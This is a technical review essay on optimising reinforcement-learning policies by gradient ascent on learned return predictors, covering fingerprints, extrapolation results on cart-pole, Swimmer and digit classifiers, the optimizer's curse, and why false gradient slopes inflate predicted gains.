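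Harb and colleagues' cart-pole and Swimmer predictors have one hidden layer of 80 ReLU units and a softmax output over return bins, so the prediction is capped but the bins' scores before the softmax are not. Far from the data, each score changes linearly along a straight path. On most such paths, one score eventually outgrows the rest and the prediction approaches that bin's midpoint, which need not be near the average return. Ascent tends to follow paths on which the scores of the highest bins outgrow the others.

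Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded output can still be wrong, although normalisation did improve accuracy in one of their tests. On proteins larger than any in the training data, normalised networks explained about 50% of the variation in the target, compared with 31% for the ordinary network. Rocha and colleagues argue that a constant output can be more dangerous than an obviously excessive one, because a plausible middling number arouses less suspicion.

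Bounding the output also doesn't stop an unfamiliar input from getting the highest prediction. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, explain how layer normalisation limits the output of a value network, which scores actions in given states. Normalising the last hidden layer fixes the length of its vector of values. ReLU can only shorten that vector, and the score is a weighted sum of its entries, so the size of the final weights limits the score and prevents enormous overestimates.

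*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) trains value networks on four fixed datasets and then finds the actions that the networks score highest. Actions in the data averaged between 0.62 and 0.84 of the maximum possible size. The highest-scoring actions averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 without layer normalisation, and nearly the same, between 0.94 and 0.99, with it. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) describes the same tendency toward extreme actions in networks without normalisation.

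### Bounded and unbounded inputs

Those actions could not go beyond the edge because each part of an action had a lower and an upper limit, which confined the actions to a box. Fingerprints are also bounded when the policy's outputs are. Harb and colleagues' cart-pole fingerprints are probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues assume a bounded set of actions. Raw weights have no natural limits, and Bohlinger and Peters had to clip theirs to stop them growing.

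Straight-line continuation should therefore be less dangerous with fingerprints than with raw weights, because fingerprints lie in a box and any straight line has a highest point there. In the one-dimensional example, if x could not exceed 5, the line's prediction would be at most 90.7 and its error at most 15.7, but with no limit on x the error can grow indefinitely. This argument is based on the form of the inputs, and the earlier comparisons of fingerprints and raw weights do not test it separately.

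Suppose the two-weight cart-pole policy pushes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wφ)), where φ is the pole's lean in radians and b is zero. When the pole leans right by 0.01 radians, about half a degree, doubling w from 1,000 to 2,000 changes this probability by less than 0.0001. The policy behaves almost exactly as before, so a predictor that takes fingerprints gives it almost the same score. If a raw-weight predictor had learned to add 0.1 steps for each unit of w and extrapolated linearly, it would add 100 steps to the predicted return. With a fingerprint, ascent also slows near the sides of the box, because the probabilities become less sensitive to the weights.

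A box can still leave room for large errors. A cart-pole fingerprint from 20 probing states contains 20 independent probabilities, since the two in each state add up to 1. Suppose these all lie between 0.3 and 0.7 in the training data, and raising the right action's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 in any one state adds 2 steps to the predicted return. If an uncapped predictor continues each trend in a straight line, raising that probability from 0.5 to 1 adds 5 steps in one state and 100 steps across all 20. From a starting prediction of 20, ascent could reach 120, although the maximum return in Harb and colleagues' experiment was 100. If the policy's outputs are unbounded, the fingerprint is too, and the prediction no longer has even this limit.

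## Experiments that passed the best training policy

Most of the evidence that ascent can find policies better than any in the predictor's training data comes from a few small experiments published between 2020 and 2022. Harb and colleagues ran the first, on cart-pole and Swimmer, and Faccio and colleagues ran more Swimmer tests the same year. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) then tried larger policies and image classifiers. In every test in the table, the researchers froze a predictor, climbed it from new random starting points, and measured the resulting policies' actual performance. The highest possible return on cart-pole was 100, and the best Swimmer policies in these papers earned about 360.

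| Test | Source | Best in the training data | After ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, linear policies | Harb and colleagues | 30, after filtering | about 70 |
| Cart-pole, one hidden layer | Harb and colleagues | 30, after filtering | close to 100 |
| Swimmer, one hidden layer | Harb and colleagues | not reported | about 250 at best |
| Swimmer, linear policies | Faccio and colleagues | 225 | 297 |
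| Swimmer, fixed data from bad policies | Faccio and colleagues | 58 | 237, later 167 |
| Digit classifiers | Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues | 12% accuracy, after filtering | about 65% accuracy |
| Swimmer, linear policies climbed on a predictor of deep ones | Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues | 360 | 345 |

### Cart-pole with the good policies removed

Harb and colleagues trained their cart-pole predictors only on random policies with average returns of at most 30. With either kind of input, ascent raised the returns of linear policies to about 70. When the predictor's input was fingerprints, ascent raised the returns of policies with a hidden layer to close to 100 from all five starting points.

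The limit of 30 is artificial. For linear policies, the discarded data contained better policies than ascent produced, so anyone who wanted a good linear policy and had already run the 100,000 episodes would have done better to keep the best of the original 1,000. The experiment is still informative about extrapolation, because the predictor was trained only on policies that averaged 30 or less, yet its gradient kept pointing towards better policies well past that level.

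The result is stronger for policies with a hidden layer. The best random policies with a hidden layer scored much lower than the best linear ones, so an ascent that came close to 100 beat both the training policies and the discarded ones.

Filtering by return probably still left the predictor many examples with weights similar to those of the discarded policies, because all the policies came from the same random process. The space of linear cart-pole policies is also small. Such a policy turns two weighted sums of the four observations into two probabilities, and only the difference between the sums matters. Four numbers, or five with a constant term, therefore determine its behaviour, and several hundred examples can cover that space fairly well. The linear ascents clearly went beyond the returns in the training data, but they may hardly have gone beyond the range of weights. A task where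 every good policy had weights unlike those of any random policy would be a harder test.

### Swimmer

On Swimmer, the best of Harb and colleagues' five ascents reached a return of about 250. They don't report the best return among their 2,000 training policies, so this result doesn't show that the ascent exceeded it.

Harb and colleagues compare the ascents with DDPG, SAC and TD3, three standard methods for continuous control, and all five ascents finished above all three algorithms. The comparison favours the ascents because the standard algorithms discount later rewards, which Harb and colleagues say makes them short-sighted on Swimmer. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, compared with about 61% at 0.999. Faccio and colleagues found that DDPG could not learn Swimmer with the usual discounting but improved greatly with weaker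 discounting. The return predictor instead estimates the undiscounted return, which the comparison measures.

Faccio and colleagues later gave the result of Harb and colleagues' experiment as about 180, not 250. The 250 is the best of five ascents, and the 180 is probably an average, since Faccio and colleagues describe it as a final expected return on new policies. The five ascents would average about 180 if the other four averaged 162. Neither paper confirms that 180 is an average, but if it is, it is a better estimate than 250 of the return from a single ascent.

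In their Swimmer test, Faccio and colleagues stopped their interleaved algorithm after 100,000 time steps, or about 100 episodes, froze the predictor and climbed it from five random linear policies. The resulting policies reached an average return of 297, while the best return in the training data was 225.

The stored policies all contained exploration noise, which could have lowered their returns. But the climbed policies also outperformed the noise-free policy that the algorithm was training at that point, so removing this noise does not explain the gain.

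Measured returns did influence the result in another way, through the ascent step size. Faccio and colleagues used 0.02, which they had tuned and found to work particularly well for this predictor on Swimmer. Tuning means running climbed policies in the environment and keeping the setting that does best, much like choosing a stopping point by measured return. A practitioner with no test episodes could not have tuned the step size this way.

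The same algorithm could achieve returns higher than 297. When Faccio and colleagues let it run for a million time steps, its linear policies reached an average return of 350 over 20 runs. Ascent on the frozen predictor found policies better than any in the first 100 episodes, but not as good as those found by longer ordinary training.

### Fixed data from bad policies

The largest gain relative to the data comes from another Swimmer test by Faccio and colleagues. They collected a fixed dataset of 100,000 time steps by running a random linear policy and changing the noise on its weights every 200 steps. Each episode therefore used five different policies, and the whole dataset used about 500. No policy in the dataset ran for a full episode, so they used V(s, θ), which can learn from single steps.

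The best policy in this dataset had a return of only 58, because every policy in it was a noisy copy of the same untrained one. After 7,000 updates of the predictor, Faccio and colleagues climbed it from five new random policies and obtained a return of 237, about four times the best return in the dataset. This test is more realistic than the cart-pole one, where good policies had been filtered out.

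When Faccio and colleagues trained the predictor for longer on the same data, the policies found by climbing it got worse, and their return eventually fell to 167. This decline depends on the number of predictor updates rather than the number of ascent steps, so it is separate from the peaks within a single ascent. Faccio and colleagues do not explain it. The predictor may have begun to fit accidental features of the fixed dataset, which would do little harm near the data but could make its slope inaccurate farther away. Its training targets also included its own estimates of later rewards, so errors in them could have reinforced one another.

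Even the lower figure, 167, is nearly three times the best training return, so the improvement did not depend on stopping the predictor's training at the right moment, although reaching 237 did. Faccio and colleagues could see which predictor was best to climb because they ran the climbed policies, a comparison that someone with only the fixed dataset could not have made.

### Larger policies and less gradual tasks

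Faccio and colleagues succeeded with frozen predictors mainly when the policies were linear. When the policies had two hidden layers of 64 units, climbing the predictor could produce policies that matched the one the algorithm was training, but only on simple tasks, such as driving a weak car up a hill, and only early in training.

Besides the distance between the stored policies and the random starting points, the number of weights probably contributed. In Swimmer, the policy receives eight measurements and outputs two joint movements, so a linear policy with constant terms has 18 weights. The policy with two hidden layers has 4,866. Even a linear approximation of the return needs one slope per weight, and 100 episodes can determine 18 slopes but not 4,866. A neural network predictor can learn from fewer examples if only a few combinations of weights affect the return, but it must first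 learn those combinations, which are hard to find from raw weights.

Fingerprints reduce this problem. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues trained a predictor on deep Swimmer policies, using 200 probing states to represent each policy with 400 numbers instead of tens of thousands of weights. They then optimized linear policies by gradient ascent on the predictor, and these reached an average return of 345. The best deep policy in the training data earned 360, which left hardly any room for improvement, since the best policy in the same paper earned 364. The test therefore shows that a predictor's gradient can be useful for a new policy architecture, but it can't show whether ascent would have passed the best training policy if that policy had earned less.

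The return-conditioned generators of Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues also stayed within the range of returns seen in training. After training, the team requested returns across that range and ran each generated policy for ten episodes. On Swimmer and Hopper, the achieved returns followed the requests fairly closely. The team concludes that a single generator can produce policies with any return seen during training, but makes no such claim about higher returns. The slightly higher returns it requested during training tested the predictor only just past its data.

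The generator could not produce policies with intermediate returns on two other tasks, Inverted Pendulum (a balancing task similar to cart-pole) and Mountain Car (the task with the weak car). As the requested return increased, the achieved return stayed low and then jumped to a high value. Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues suggest that intermediate returns may be hard or even impossible to achieve on some tasks, for example when a policy earns a large reward for reaching a goal and little before that.

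Such jumps are a serious obstacle to passing a training ceiling. In Mountain Car, the car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed for the hill. Each push reduces the return slightly, and reaching the top earns a large reward. If no policy in the training data reaches the top, the policies that push least have the highest returns. Ascent on a predictor that fits the data perfectly would then lead towards a policy that keeps the car still. That policy's return would be about zero, which is slightly above the training ceiling but far below the return of a successful policy. In Faccio and colleagues' experiments, DDPG's average return on this task was also about zero, which they attribute to how rarely it encountered a positive reward.

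Returns change more gradually on cart-pole and Swimmer. A cart-pole policy that chooses the right action slightly more often keeps the pole up slightly longer, and a worm that coordinates its joints slightly better swims slightly farther. Bad policies on these tasks therefore provide information about what good policies do. The published successes are evidence about tasks like these, and there is little reason to expect the same results on tasks where returns jump.

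### Predicted values beside true ones

A climbed policy that beats the training data shows that the predictor's slope was useful, but doesn't show that the predicted return was accurate. For the cart-pole and Swimmer ascents, Harb and colleagues and Faccio and colleagues report the climbed policies' real returns but not their predicted ones, so readers can't tell how far apart the two were.

Harb and colleagues compared predictions with true values on a toy task with two states and two actions. A policy is a pair of probabilities, one for choosing the first action in each state, so all possible policies fill a square. They trained the predictor on 20 random policies and tested it on 20 others. Because they knew exactly how the task worked, they could calculate the true return and gradient for every policy. The predictor's gradients closely resembled the true ones, with some differences near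 the edges of the square. Ascent on the predictor took a less direct route than ascent on the true return, but both reached the optimal policy within 100 steps.

The optimal policy always takes the first action in both states, so it lies in a corner of the square. No randomly drawn policy would lie exactly there, so ascent had to go slightly beyond its data. But it could not go far without leaving the square, and 20 examples are plenty for two dimensions. This confirms that the method can work when the predictor is accurate almost everywhere.

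Faccio and colleagues made a similar comparison on a task with a single position. The agent starts at position 1 and chooses a movement at each step. It loses reward equal to the square of its position plus the square of its movement, so the best strategy is to approach zero in moderate steps. A linear policy has one weight and one constant. Faccio and colleagues ran 10,000 such policies, with both numbers between −5 and 5, and plotted their true returns beside the predicted ones. Early in training, the predictions were good only near policies the algorithm had already tried. After 1,000 episodes, they were more accurate across the whole range. The plot supports the idea that a predictor can learn the overall shape of the return, but it is a weak test of extrapolation because the predictor had so many examples for a policy of only two numbers.

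The digit experiment by Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues is the only one in the table that both passes a training ceiling and compares predicted with true performance along the way. The policy is a small network that looks at images of handwritten digits and gives a probability for each of the ten digits. Its return is minus the cross-entropy loss, so it is higher when the network gives the correct digit a higher probability. In each of 90,000 rounds, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues added noise to a random network, tested it on 1,024 images, and kept it only if its accuracy on them was below 12%. They trained a predictor with 200 probing states on the networks they kept. They then climbed the predictor from a new random network, without using any more images, and reached an accuracy of about 65% on test images.

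Guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. On 1,024 images, a guesser's accuracy varies by chance by about one percentage point in either direction, so the networks in the training data were hardly distinguishable from guessers. Reaching 65% was still possible because the predictor learned from losses, which carry more information than accuracies. A network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. If it raises the probability of the correct digit to 0.11, its loss falls to 2.21, although another digit may still have the highest probability. Small differences in loss among bad networks can therefore show which changes help, long before those changes affect accuracy.

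The task is also simpler than control because a digit classifier's answer to one image has no effect on the next image, so improving individual answers is enough to improve the total. In Swimmer or cart-pole, a bad action changes all the states that follow.

Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues averaged five runs and plotted the predicted and true performance at each stage of the ascent. They describe the prediction as quite accurate for the first 80 gradient steps, after which performance degraded. This is direct evidence that predicted gains can be mostly real at first, even well above the best return in the training data, and later become unreliable. The number of accurate steps depends on the step size, the networks and the data, and they could find it only by measuring the true performance.

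Accuracy on the same images was higher when Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues kept testing networks and retraining the predictor on the new data during the climb. It reached 82.5% with 10 probing states and 87% with 50. The experiments with and without new data also differed in other settings, so the gap between them does not precisely measure the value of new data.

### Comparisons with standard training methods

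Beating the best training policy is a modest achievement if ordinary training would easily do better. Several papers therefore use return predictors as a complete training method, collecting new episodes throughout, and compare the final policies with those of standard algorithms. These comparisons indicate how well the approach works beyond small tasks, but they don't test extrapolation from a frozen predictor.

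The early results varied greatly by task. In 2022 experiments by Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, the method reached an average return of 2,969 on Hopper, compared with 1,634 for DDPG. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it reached only 3,067, compared with DDPG's 10,695. The researchers attribute the gap to DDPG's ability to assign credit to parts of an episode, whereas a return predictor learns only from the total return. On Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target, all their predictors failed while DDPG quickly succeeded. They suspect that searching among policy weights is difficult for that task.

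Sebastian Griesbach produced the 2023 benchmark, cited by Bai and colleagues, in which early methods could not compete with TD3. In his university profile, *Reinforcement Learning and Computational Decision-Making*, he describes a master's thesis on improving value functions that take a policy as input.

Bai and colleagues argue that the benchmark does not rule out the whole idea, because the methods tested lacked several features of later systems, including large groups of value networks, more frequent updates and layer normalisation. This objection is reasonable but only a partial defence, since Bai and colleagues also added these features to SAC and TD3 and found that both improved substantially. Better training techniques can therefore make a method that takes the policy as input perform well without showing that the policy input is responsible.

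Bohlinger and Peters had a more favourable result in 2025. On their Ant task, their method roughly matched PPO and SAC, two standard algorithms, but it needed at least 2,048 simulations running in parallel. This fits the argument about slopes, because a walking robot's policy has many weights, and the predictor needs returns from many different policies to learn which changes to those weights are useful.

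They also had to clip the policy's weights, which otherwise kept growing. Clipping may have kept new policies in a region that earlier policies had already explored, so that the stored returns remained relevant.

Clipping alone would not make the predictor accurate within those limits. Bohlinger and Peters also relied on new episodes to correct its overestimates, whereas the frozen predictors of 2020 to 2022 were not corrected this way.

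## How ascent turns prediction errors into false gains

A frozen predictor can exaggerate a gain even if its errors average out to zero. Picking the policy with the highest predicted return favours overrated policies, just as picking the highest recorded return favours lucky ones. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one they rate highest. Gradient ascent also selects for high predictions, and it finds overrated policies far more efficiently than picking from a list does.

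### Choosing the highest prediction

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let A be the policy with the highest predicted return and B the policy with the highest true return. A's prediction is at least as high as B's, and A's true return is at most B's, so A's prediction error is at least as large as B's. The choice of B does not depend on the predictions, so B's error averages zero. A's error therefore averages zero or more.

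The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. If all the true returns are equal and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average overestimate is 0.85σ for three candidates and 1.54σ for ten, according to Smith and Winkler. A table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51σ for 100. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) provides an approximate formula that gives 3.24σ for 1,000 and 4.87σ for a million. On the cart-pole task, a σ of about 10 steps would inflate the best of 1,000 predictions by about 32 steps.

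The overestimate is largest when the true returns are equal, because the predictions then differ only in their errors. It shrinks as the true returns spread out, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are σ apart, their original article put the average overestimate at 0.22σ, and their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* raised it to 0.54σ.

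Shared errors also reduce the effect. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate has a 75% chance of being too high, so the option with the higher estimate is usually overrated. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the average overestimate is zero. A return predictor's errors for two similar policies probably match closely, since the same network computes both predictions. Picking the best of 1,000 near-copies of one policy would therefore inflate the prediction by much less than 3.24σ.

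If the true returns vary too, part of a high prediction is real. Suppose the true returns are normally distributed with variance τ², and the errors are independent of them with variance σ². On average, a policy whose predicted return is D above the mean has a true return above the mean by

D × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If the policies' true returns and the prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 10 steps, half of a policy's predicted advantage over the average is real. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 20 steps, only a fifth is real, so a policy predicted to be 50 steps better than average is typically 10 steps better.

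*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to make this kind of correction to every estimate before choosing. When all the errors have the same variance, the correction lowers expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. When some estimates are noisier than others, it can change the choice. A commenter on the same page describes ten boxes of coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labelled 50, with no error. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but random errors give them labels from 36 to 60. Picking the highest label yields 45 coins instead of 50. Return predictors have the same problem if their errors are larger for unfamiliar policies, because ranking by predicted return then favours those policies.

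Ben-Haim objects that this remedy needs probability distributions that the decision-maker may not have. Measured returns can be used to estimate τ and σ for policies like those in the training data, but not for the policies that ascent will reach. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best method for estimating the value of a chosen option differs from the best method for minimising regret about the choice.

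The same bias appears when an optimiser adjusts a decision to improve its estimated objective, instead of picking from a list. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this bias to overfitting, in which a model performs better on its training data than on new data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which no policy has any true gain, yet the predicted gain of the selected policy stays well above zero.

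### Climbing the error's slope

Adding candidates increases the overestimate slowly, since going from a thousand to a million adds only 1.6σ. Ascent instead finds the small change in weights that raises the prediction fastest, and that rise can come from the true return or from the error.

Write the predicted return as Ĵ = J + e, so that its gradient is ∇J + ∇e. If the steps are very small, ascent is close to continuous movement in the direction of this gradient, at a speed equal to its length. The rate at which any quantity changes is then the dot product of its own gradient with ∇J + ∇e:

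- predicted return: |∇J + ∇e|²
- true return: |∇J|² + ∇J·∇e
- prediction error: |∇e|² + ∇J·∇e

The second and third rates add up to the first. The term |∇e|², the sum of the squared slopes of the error, is never negative, so ascent tends to increase the error even if the predictor has no general bias towards overrating policies.

The term ∇J·∇e is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular. That is a natural first assumption for policies with many weights, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. With 10,000 weights, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.01. Under this assumption, the real share of the predicted gain at any moment is

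|∇J|² / (|∇J|² + |∇e|²).

This resembles the formula for choosing from a list, with squared slopes in place of variances. It also shows why the last part of a climb is the least trustworthy. Near the best possible policy, the slope of the true return, |∇J|, approaches zero, but the error can be as steep there as anywhere else, in which case almost all of the predicted gain is false.

Ascent stops where the slopes of the true return and the prediction error cancel, not at the true optimum. Suppose the true return is 100 − x²/2, which peaks at x = 0, and the error is 4x. The predicted return, 100 − x²/2 + 4x, peaks at x = 4, where the prediction is 108 and the true return is 92.

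*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves a similar result for value networks such as DDPG's. It compares the policy reached by a small step along the network's gradient with the policy reached by an equally small step along the true gradient. The first policy has the higher estimated value, but the second has the higher true value. So if the network does not underestimate the second policy, it must either overestimate the first or get it exactly right. The argument has the same structure as Ben-Haim's proof.

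Fujimoto and colleagues also measured DDPG's value estimates during training on Hopper and Walker. The estimates were clearly higher than the true values, which the team obtained by running the policy for 1,000 episodes. Unlike a frozen return predictor, DDPG's value network is trained partly on its own estimates, so errors can also spread from one update to the next.

In practice, ascent takes steps of finite size, so curvature affects the true gain. *When Do Surrogate Updates Improve Decisions?* (Shen, 2026) shows that the true gain from a step is the dot product of the true gradient and the step, plus or minus a curvature term that grows at most with the square of the step's length. Adding up the gains from each step gives the true gain along the whole path. A step mostly in false directions is longer than it needs to be, so it can lose more to curvature.

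### Ten thousand small errors

Suppose a policy has 10,001 weights. Raising the first weight by 1 increases the true return by 1, and the predictor has the correct slope for this weight. At the starting point, the true return has no slope in the other 10,000 weights, but the predictor has a false slope of 0.02 in each. Together, the false slopes contribute 10,000 × 0.02² = 4 to the squared length of the predictor's gradient, while the true slope contributes 1. Gradient ascent therefore raises the predicted return at a rate of 5 and the true return at a rate of 1, so 80% of the predicted gain is false from the start.

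So far the true return only rises more slowly than predicted. For it to fall, ∇J·∇e has to drop below −|∇J|², which means that the error must rise steeply enough in directions where the true return falls. Curvature can produce this situation. Suppose moving any of the 10,000 weights a distance y from its starting value lowers the true return by 0.005y², a curvature of 0.01, and the predictor misses this because it continues in straight lines. After time t, the first weight has moved by t and each of the others by 0.02t. The predicted gain is 5t and the true gain is

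t − 10,000 × 0.005 × (0.02t)² = t − 0.02t².

| Time | Predicted gain | True gain | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| 25 | 125 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 40 | 200 | 8 | 192 |
| 50 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| 60 | 300 | −12 | 312 |

The true gain peaks at t = 25. By then the first weight has raised the true return by 25, and the other 10,000 weights have together lowered it by 12.5. Each of those 10,000 weights has moved by at most 0.5 and lowered the true return by only 0.00125. Optimisation past this point, called over-optimisation, raises the predicted return but lowers the true one. The predicted return rises at the same rate before and after the peak, so it can't be used to detect when over-optimisation begins.

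Random search would barely find these errors. A random weight change of length 1 alters the error by about 0.02, because some false slopes raise the prediction and others lower it. The best of a million such changes would raise the error by about 0.1, while a change of the same length along the error's gradient raises it by 2.

Adam, the optimiser Harb and colleagues used, can make the problem worse. When the gradients are steady, its scaling makes a weight with a slope of 0.02 move about as fast as one with a slope of 1. If every weight in the example moves a distance u, the predicted gain is 201u and the true gain is u − 50u². The true gain then peaks at only 0.005, compared with 12.5 for plain gradient ascent. This is an extreme case, because all of the true slope comes from a single weight. Adam's scaling does much less harm where the true slope is spread evenly over many weights.

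### Why the false slopes go unnoticed

A predictor with these false slopes could still do well on a test set. Suppose the training and test policies vary by about 10 in the first weight and by about 0.1 in each of the others, so their true returns vary by about 10. The false slopes shift a typical prediction by only 0.2, because the 10,000 small contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. But ascent moves each of those weights in whichever direction raises the prediction, and if each moves by the same 0.1, the contributions add up to 20. Qian and colleagues therefore ask for accuracy along the optimiser's path, which an ordinary test set does not measure.

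As with the deep Swimmer policies, there may also be too few examples to determine all the slopes. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) includes a task whose inputs are the 5,126 weights of a Hopper policy and whose data contain 3,200 policies. There are at least 1,926 independent directions in weight space in which those policies do not differ at all, however they are chosen, so the data give no information about the slope of the return in those directions.

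A neural network's predictions can still slope in those directions. Plain gradient descent changes each first-layer unit's incoming weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so any part of those weights perpendicular to all the training inputs keeps its random initial value unless the training method also shrinks the weights. The network can therefore fit all 3,200 policies perfectly and have arbitrary slopes in the other 1,926 directions, and ascent will follow them.

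Even where data are plentiful, accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate slopes. An error of 0.1 sin(100x) never exceeds 0.1, but its slope reaches 10. Return predictors usually learn from returns alone, not from true gradients. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) reports that an optimiser accepted about 70% of the steps suggested by a neural network trained with gradient information, but 15% of those suggested by a network trained without it.

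Slopes can also be wrong when a predictor has very few inputs. *Differentiable Surrogate for Detector Simulation and Design with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a network that predicts how two design parameters affect a detector's performance. The network reproduced the general behaviour of each slope, but at low and high energies the combined gradient sometimes pointed the wrong way.

Trabucco and colleagues' benchmark suggests that the number of dimensions is only part of the explanation, and that the shape of the true function and the coverage of the data matter as well. They compare methods by the best true score among 128 proposed designs, averaged over eight trials. On the Hopper policies, plain gradient ascent on a learned predictor scored 1.04, compared with 1.0 for the best policy in the data, but the standard deviation across trials was 0.48. On a task with 60 inputs describing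 the body of a simulated Ant robot, and 25,009 designs in the data, plain ascent scored only 0.29, about half the 0.57 of the best design in the data. But it beat the best training example in designing superconducting materials, a task with 86 inputs and a similar amount of data.

### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gives a wrong output. To fool an image classifier, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the score of a wrong class, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. If each of N pixels has a slope of size s and the attacker changes each by ε, the score rises by about Nsε. Random changes of the same size would typically alter it by only √N × sε. With 10,000 pixels, the attacker's changes move the score 100 times as far as random ones typically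 would, the same ratio as 20 to 0.2 in the example above.

An attack on an image classifier doesn't change the correct answer. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so the whole change in the output is error. In the terms used above, ∇J is zero, and so is the real share of the gain. Ascent on a return predictor uses the same procedure, but the true return can improve, so the result is usually a mixture of real and false gains. An attacker also usually keeps the alteration small so that it goes unnoticed, whereas nothing built into ascent limits the size of its changes.

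Trabucco and colleagues call the similarity to adversarial examples superficial, although they too describe optimised designs that "fool" the model. One standard defence against adversarial examples is to make the network's output change more smoothly with its input, but they point out that this may not help when the true function is not smooth. In some control tasks it is not, since a small change in the policy's weights can decide whether a robot falls over. A predictor smoothed enough to remove false slopes might also miss real ones.

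The connection helps to explain why some safeguards that work on random inputs fail under ascent. For example, the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found did not occur when they altered images along a gradient. In *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write that optimisers exploit a model's errors and move towards "adversarial regions" where it overestimates performance. "Exploit" here means only that ascent reaches policies that score well because the predictor overrates them.

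### When most of the gain is real

The argument is weakest when the error's gradient is parallel to the true one. If ∇e = k∇J, the predictor's gradient is (1 + k)∇J. For any k above −1, ascent moves in the right direction, and the real gain is 1/(1 + k) times the predicted gain. With k = 1, the predictor predicts twice the real gain, but every small step still improves the policy. With k = −0.5, the real gain is twice the predicted one. Binned predictors can underestimate gains in this way near their ceiling. In the earlier example of a policy with one weight, the gradients of all errors are parallel to the true gradient because there is only one direction.

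With many weights, the predicted and true gradients are unlikely to align exactly, but following the predicted gradient still raises the true return at first if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Shen measured this angle while training a language model, comparing the gradient of its training loss with that of the task reward. The cosine was only 0.074, an angle of about 86 degrees. After Shen deliberately corrupted the training signal, the cosine fell to −0.605, and all five runs included updates that reduced the training loss but made the model's decisions worse.

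False gains are also smaller when few directions matter. If only 20 weights in the example had false slopes of 0.02, their squares would add up to 0.008, and more than 99% of the initial predicted gain would be real. With 100 false slopes, the true gain would peak at 1,250 instead of 12.5. This fits the successes with linear policies, which have few weights. It may also help explain why fingerprints worked for Harb and colleagues' larger cart-pole policies when raw weights did not. With a fingerprint of 20 probabilities, the predictor can have false slopes in at most 20 independent directions, however many weights the policy has.

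Restricting the directions may exclude some that lead to better policies. Shen proves a version of this trade-off for training in general. Allowing more parameters to change improves the best available result, but it can also widen the mismatch between the gradient used in training and the gradient of the true objective.

Early stopping can preserve a real gain even when most of the predicted gain is false. In the example with 10,000 false slopes, the policy at t = 5 has a predicted gain of 25 and a true gain of 4.5. Stopping at t = 25 would give the best policy on the path, but finding that point requires measured returns or other information from outside the predictor. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues' digit experiment followed a similar course. A short climb can therefore improve the policy even when the predicted returns are badly wrong, provided that the predictor's gradient points less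 than 90 degrees from the true one.

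## Where the predictor has to be accurate

An ordinary test set can miss the places where ascent follows a slope in the predictor that the true return doesn't have. More data can lower the average error, but for some kinds of function, even excellent average accuracy is not enough to prevent these false slopes.

### Optimisation from samples

Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, study a problem they call optimisation from samples. An algorithm receives random inputs with their scores and must choose a good input without asking for more scores. The number of samples may grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. The algorithm succeeds if it reliably reaches some fixed fraction of the highest possible score. Climbing a frozen return predictor is one way to attempt this, with policies as the inputs and returns as the scores.

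Balkanski and colleagues prove that some functions are easy to learn from samples and easy to optimise with queries, yet no algorithm can optimise them from samples alone. Their example is coverage functions, which describe problems like choosing k clinic sites to reach as many people as possible. From random examples, an algorithm can learn to predict closely how many people almost any choice of sites would reach. If it can query any choice of sites, it can add the most useful site at each step and reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. With only samples, the fraction that any algorithm can guarantee falls towards zero as the number of sites grows, even if the algorithm is given the districts each site serves and lacks only the districts' populations.

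In the proof, one good group of sites is hidden among many bad ones. Sites in the good group serve mostly different people, while sites in a bad group serve many of the same people. A small sample contains too few sites from any one group for this overlap to show, and a large sample contains so many other sites that nearly everyone has a clinic anyway. So even if the samples reveal the groups, they don't show which one is good.

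Balkanski and Singer give an example with simpler arithmetic in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*. The scores are reversed here so that higher is better. There are n switches, and √n of them are secretly special. If all the special switches are on, the score is 1 − b/(2n), where b is the number of ordinary switches that are on. Otherwise, the score is 1/2 − s/(2n), where s is the total number of switches that are on.

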